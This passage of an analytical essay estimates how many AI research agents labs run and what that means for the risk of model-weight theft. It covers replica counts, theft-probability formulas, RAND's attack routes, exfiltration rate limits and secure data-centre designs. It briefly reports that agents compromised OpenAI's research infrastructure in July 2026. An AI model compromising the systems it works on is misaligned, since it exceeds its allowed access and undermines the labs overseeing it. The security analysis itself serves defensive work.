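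Customer demand competes with both experiments and research agents for compute. OpenAI says that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity to run them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI. A company in this position has a strong reason to sell more tokens and do less research. But chips used for experiments could serve customers just as well as chips used for agents, so high demand shrinks the total research budget without changing how the company should divide it between the two.

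### Proposals to publish the split

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Two of them track how a company divides its compute and its research spending. One would record how much compute a company uses for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for its own agents, and for customers. If agents gained compute relative to customers, that would suggest more automation, whereas a company that was simply growing might increase both together. The other measure is compute's share of all research spending:

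compute spending on research ÷ total research spending × 100

Chan and colleagues think companies could calculate both quite easily. Labs already keep detailed records of compute to control costs, and software could label each job by its purpose. The share of spending is easier to calculate and less sensitive, but harder to interpret, because it would rise whether a company replaced staff with agents, did a larger training run or paid more for chips.

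The detailed split is commercially sensitive because it reveals how much compute a lab has and how it does research. Many companies stopped disclosing even their training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Companies would need common definitions, since labs might differ on whether a job counts as training or as an experiment.

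Regular figures for the compute used by agents and experiments would also provide evidence about σ. If agents became much more productive per chip and labs then moved compute from agents to experiments, as Dean expects, the two would look like complements. If the agents' share kept growing instead, they would look more like substitutes. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI doesn't show which they are, because in early 2026 its researchers had only just begun to use agents and were probably far from the best split of compute.

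## What the counts mean for the exposure of the weights

Whoever obtains a model's weights can run the model without the company's monitoring or restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that stealing a model takes far fewer resources than building one. Training requires enormous amounts of data, compute and know-how, while a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough compute to run it. One of the forecasts behind AI 2027 is that someone will steal AI companies' models because the companies protect them poorly.

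Research agents only exchange text with a replica, much as customers do. A thief would look for the weights in the memory of the chips that run the model, the storage those chips load it from, or the backups a lab saves during training. To estimate how exposed the weights are, we therefore have to convert the number of agents into numbers of replicas and machines.

### From agents to machines

Dividing the number of agents by the batch size gives the number of replicas, and multiplying that by the chips per replica gives the number of chips. The lab chooses the batch size and the number of chips per replica. Nvidia links 72 chips in each rack of its GB200 and GB300 systems, so 72 is a plausible size for a large replica. The table converts Anthropic's 30,000 agents into replicas and chips. The lower rows assume that only a fifth of the agents are writing at any moment, and that the lab moves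 the others' caches off the chips.

| | Replicas | Chips, 8 per replica | Chips, 72 per replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents, batch of 100 | 300 | 2,400 | 21,600 |
| 30,000 agents, batch of 1,000 | 30 | 240 | 2,160 |
| 6,000 agents writing, batch of 100 | 60 | 480 | 4,320 |
| 6,000 agents writing, batch of 1,000 | 6 | 48 | 432 |

The same agents could occupy 48 chips or 21,600. At Dean's 2.5 H100e per chip, 21,600 chips are equivalent to 54,000 H100e, or 4.5% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A lab that wanted very fast copies would serve only 100 of them from 72 chips. Choosing speed therefore makes the weights less secure, because each copy takes up a larger share of a replica.

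*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives figures for the DeepSeek-R1 model that show how much the set-up can change the result. One server with eight H100s can serve about 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, so a lab would need 1,875 servers to run 30,000 agents, each server with a complete set of the weights. With short inputs, LMSYS measured a decoding rate of 2,787 tokens per second per chip on a cluster of 96 H100s that works as one system. Two such clusters could produce as many tokens per second as the 1,875 servers.

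The large clusters are also about 80 times cheaper to use, at $0.26 per million tokens instead of $21, so a lab that only wanted to save money would end up with few replicas. Agents with long histories would need more than two clusters, but keeping the number of replicas low would still save money.

### DeepSeek's service as an example

In 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its service, which Atlas Cloud repeats in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek uses separate groups of servers to read input and to write output. A reading group has four servers with 32 chips in total, a writing group has 18 servers with 144 chips in total, and each group holds one complete set of weights.

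The account doesn't give the number of groups, but we can estimate it from the other figures. A server reads about 73,700 tokens per second or writes about 14,800. Reading the day's 608 billion input tokens therefore took about 95 servers, and writing its 168 billion output tokens took another 131, for a total close to the reported average of 227. That makes about 24 reading groups and seven writing groups, or 31 sets of weights for the service's roughly 93,000 streams of text. These sets were divided between two models, V3 and R1.

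Each set served about 3,000 streams, far more than the batch of 100 in the table. But the histories of DeepSeek's users averaged only about 5,000 tokens of cached text. If research agents averaged 27,000 tokens and the batches shrank in proportion, each set would serve about 550 agents. A lab would then need 54 sets of weights, on roughly 400 servers, to run 30,000 agents.

DeepSeek also moved machines between uses, running its service on as many as 278 servers by day and giving some of them to research and training at night. Researchers' code therefore runs on machines that held the weights of a public service a few hours earlier. Unless the company clears those machines carefully, the number of servers in use at one moment understates how many could expose the weights.

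### The machines in AI 2027

Dean's research agents would occupy 4,000 in-house chips in early 2027 and 10,000 by the end of the year. In the arrangement that reproduces his quarterly figures, these chips form 1,000 replicas all year, so the number of agents doubles while the number of copies of the weights in use stays the same.

Dean allows 550 watts per H100e in 2027, so a chip worth 100 H100e would draw about 55 kilowatts. Running research agents on 6% of the company's 15 million H100e would take about half a gigawatt. The company could put those chips at one site or spread them over ten, and that choice would matter more to a security team than whether the chips ran 300,000 agents or 600,000.

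Serving customers usually takes more replicas than research does. In Dean's shares for 2026, serving customers takes seven times as much compute as running research agents. If both groups used the same model with the same batch sizes, the agents would account for one replica in eight. The agents matter much more when a company keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with the internal model its staff rated above Mythos 5. The replicas that serve research and the machines that train and test the model are then most of the places where a thief could find it.

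### Does every extra machine add risk?

It seems natural that ten times as many machines would mean ten times as much risk. Suppose each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a break-in that exposes the weights, and that the break-ins are independent of one another. Then

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for one machine and n is the number of machines. For 1,000 machines the formula gives 9.5%, and for 10,000 it gives 63%. On these assumptions, a lab that expanded from 1,000 machines to 10,000 would go from probably keeping its model to probably losing it.

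Break-ins are not independent, however, because a lab's machines run the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in one machine can often use it on all of them. RAND gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND also expects the most capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws in common software. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) notes that leading labs can have up to billions of lines of code, so attackers have a lot of software to search for flaws.

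The systems that manage a data centre are another common weakness. They start jobs, update the software built into the hardware and control the network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls this layer a "blast radius multiplier", because an attacker who takes it over can spread through a whole cluster.

We can add a shared flaw to the formula. If s is the chance that an attacker finds a way into all the machines at once, then

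chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − p)^n

The values below are assumptions, since nobody has measured s or p for an AI company.

| Machines | p = 1 in 10,000, no shared flaw | p = 1 in 10,000, s = 5% | p = 1 in 1,000,000, s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 65% | 5.9% |

With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, going from ten machines to 10,000 raises the risk by less than one percentage point if the machines are well protected, but the number of machines still matters a great deal if they are poorly protected. The machines' separate risks together exceed the shared risk above roughly s ÷ p machines, which is 500 in the third column and 50,000 in the last.

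Using more kinds of machine raises the chance that a shared flaw exposes the weights. Some labs run their models on several makes of chip, each with its own software. If a lab used three kinds of machine, and each had an independent 5% chance of a flaw that opened all machines of that kind, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 14%, even if the lab had no more machines in total. Different software on each kind would limit how far an attacker could spread, which helps against sabotage but not against theft, because a thief has to succeed on only one kind.

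### When one machine holds only part of the model

Large models don't fit on one chip, and often not on one server, so a thief who breaks into a single server may find only part of the model. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, have 256 separate blocks, or experts, plus one that every token uses. In a writing group, each chip holds two of the 256, so a server with eight chips holds 16. A thief would have to break into at least 16 of the group's 18 servers to collect all the experts. In a reading group, where each chip holds nine, the thief would need all four servers.

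The fragments can also be larger. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a scheme DeepSeek was exploring to balance the load, in which each chip would hold, for example, 16 experts but use only nine at each step. One server could then hold as many as half of all the experts, so a thief might need only two servers. When Dean runs his in-house chips for the largest number of copies, each chip would hold the whole model, so the weights would not be protected by being split across chips.

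The four servers of a reading group share software and a fast network, and the same staff manage them, so break-ins are not independent. If they were, splitting the model would nearly eliminate the danger. At 1 in 10,000 per server, the chance that one thief gets into all four would be 1 in 10^16. But an attacker who controls the cluster can read all four almost as easily as one. Such an attacker may not even need the running model, because the complete weights are also in storage. FAI points out that checkpoints, the saved states from which a lab restarts a long training run, are portable copies of the model, and that existing standards put too little emphasis on protecting them.

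Splitting therefore helps against someone who gets into one server, such as a technician or a customer who escapes from a rented machine. It does little against an attacker who has taken over the systems that all the servers depend on, and the number of machines hardly changes that attacker's chances.

A second theft of the same model also gains a thief nothing, because the first stolen set of weights can be copied as many times as needed. In the last column of the table, loading the model onto the first machine creates a risk of 5%, and the next 999 machines together add 0.1 percentage points. Going from 100 replicas to 1,000 may therefore matter much less than going from none to one. To eliminate the risk for a particularly dangerous model, a lab would have to avoid keeping the model's weights, which is a far larger sacrifice than running fewer agents.

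### Sites, staff and less secure copies

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. It sorted these attacks into nine categories by method, but they can also be grouped by what gives an attacker more opportunities.

| Routes in RAND's list | What gives an attacker more opportunities |
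|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code, flaws in access control | More software, and software shared by many machines |
| Stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | More people with access |
| Physical entry, wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment | More sites |
| Tampering by or through suppliers | More suppliers and kinds of equipment |
| Wrong settings, less secure copies of the weights | More separate places where the lab keeps the weights |
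| Attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers | More people and programs that can query the model |

None of these depends mainly on how many identical machines are in a well-guarded building. Opening another data centre brings in new guards, contractors and cooling equipment, which adding racks to an existing one mostly doesn't.

The risk of exposure can depend more on the least secure copies than on the number of copies. Suppose a lab runs its agents on 1,000 machines that each have a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the weights, for a total of 0.1%. If a researcher then puts the model on a test server with a 1% chance, that server adds ten times as much risk as the other thousand machines together. RAND considers five settings where a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers and installation on another organisation's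 premises. A lab with few agents but weights in all five could easily be more exposed than one with a million agents in a single secure centre.

RAND therefore recommends keeping the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and includes this measure in the second of its five security levels. A system at level one can probably stop amateurs, and a system at level two can probably stop most professional hackers who aren't making a special effort. Level three is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, level four most operations by states, and level five the operations to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach level five.

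RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow a company's work. Some said a company can't secure its weights unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets staff use a model without copying it can ease the conflict, since most work doesn't require reading the weights. A lab could then let 3,000 researchers direct 30,000 agents while only a few dozen people had access to the weights.

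### Secure sites for running models

Several groups have since worked on what level five would involve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want to keep updating it and to design it so that it reduces developers' productivity as little as possible. In July, NIST, the American standards agency, issued a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which draws on experience with supercomputers.

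The proposal most relevant to research agents is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for sites that only run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check their communication rules.

Research agents may be easier to protect this way than a service for customers. According to RAND's 2024 report, commercial models usually have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An agent inside a lab doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, but it does have to launch experiments, and an experiment that trains or modifies the strongest model needs that model's weights. The lab would then have to secure the experiments as well as the agents, and in Dean's forecast for late 2027 the experiments take almost six times as much compute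 as the agents.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that a thief could send weights out over the main network, over the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, or through a hidden channel. A secure site has to control all three routes.

### Where the number of agents does matter

Weights are large, which helps the defenders. RAND's fourth level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. But the limit has to leave room for the model's legitimate output, which grows with the number of agents and their speed.

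A token is about four bytes of text. Anthropic's 30,000 agents write about 300,000 tokens, or 1.2 megabytes, per second, by the rough estimate from their decisions. If a lab limited all outgoing data to that rate, a thief using the whole allowance would need 48 days to remove 5 terabytes, the size of the model in Dean's forecast. Dean's 300,000 copies in early 2027 write 69 million tokens, or 276 megabytes, per second. At that rate, the same theft would take five hours.

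A limit on each replica works better. With 1,000 replicas, each would send only 276 kilobytes per second, and removing the weights through one of them would take about 210 days. An attacker who controlled every replica could still finish in five hours. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Agents can also be a security problem themselves, because they run code, read text from outside and have permission to use company systems. RAND's list of routes to theft includes text that causes a model to run an attacker's code. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. If each agent has a small chance of creating a way to reach the weights, by mistake or otherwise, 300,000 agents create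 more chances than 30,000, no matter how few replicas serve them.

A company's ideas are even harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 routes to the techniques that make models better. These techniques are spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, whereas weights can be taken as a single file. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. Research agents write much of the code and many of the documents, so a lab with more agents produces more text worth stealing. A rival who learned the techniques could train a similar model without taking the weights.

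### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

There is little public evidence on how keeping a model in fewer places affects a lab. The best comes from 7 August 2026, when OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in higher-security environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The number of GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in a week, and a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

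These percentages imply that about a quarter of the work had involved Astra, since 85% of 0.592 × A must equal 0.172 × (1 − A), where A is its share. After the restriction, its share was about a tenth, and total use had fallen by only about 2%. The lab removed its most sensitive model from more than half of the chips that had been running it.

The figures cover reinforcement learning, a form of training, not the agents that write code and plan experiments. Researchers can often test a training method on another model, but they may find it harder to replace their best agent with a weaker one. OpenAI says most of the Astra work between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, so some of the decline may have come from tests that had finished. The number of GPUs in use also doesn't measure how much the research suffered. A week of experiments on a weaker model could teach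 researchers nearly as much as a week on Astra, or much less.

Still, the episode suggests that a lab can reduce the exposure of one model without leaving much of its hardware unused. A lab could do something similar with research agents by running its strongest model only at a secure site and giving routine work to weaker models elsewhere. The total number of agents might not change.

### What a thief could do with the weights

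A thief who takes a model from a lab with 600,000 agents can run only as many as the thief's own chips allow. At the prices in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, a server with eight H100s costs about $350,000 and runs about 16 useful sessions of DeepSeek-R1 at 17 tokens per second each. Twelve servers working as one cluster cost $4.2 million and could run about 15,700 sessions at the same speed. The cluster costs twelve times as much but could run nearly a thousand times as many sessions, which puts small groups at a disadvantage, apart from any difficulty they have getting chips.

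A larger model would cost more to start using. Dean's table lists 90 gigabytes of memory for an H100, so seven servers could barely hold his 5-terabyte model and would have no room for anyone to use it. Eight servers would cost $2.8 million and have room for about 30 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. That is far too few to automate AI research on the scale Dean describes, but it could be plenty for a criminal group that wanted help with break-ins or fraud. This is why RAND considers the barrier to misuse low once someone has the weights.

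A state could do far more. Dean expects China to have about 12% of the world's AI compute, or 12 million H100e, in a single national effort by the end of 2027, compared with 15 to 20 million for the leading company. If the company had 15 million and China divided its compute the same way, China could run about 480,000 copies of the stolen model to the company's 600,000. It would probably run them more slowly, because Dean expects Chinese-made chips to be about three years behind Nvidia's and expects only the company to have the fast in-house chips. Unlike a criminal group, China would also have compute for the experiments that the agents design.

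The advantage from a single theft would shrink as the company's models improved. In Dean's scenario, the company goes from an AI that matches the best programmers to one far beyond any human researcher within a year, so weights stolen in January would be badly out of date by December. A state that wanted to keep up would have to steal the newer models as well, or use the stolen one to improve its own. The company would have to keep protecting its weights, because each new model would give the thief another reason to try.
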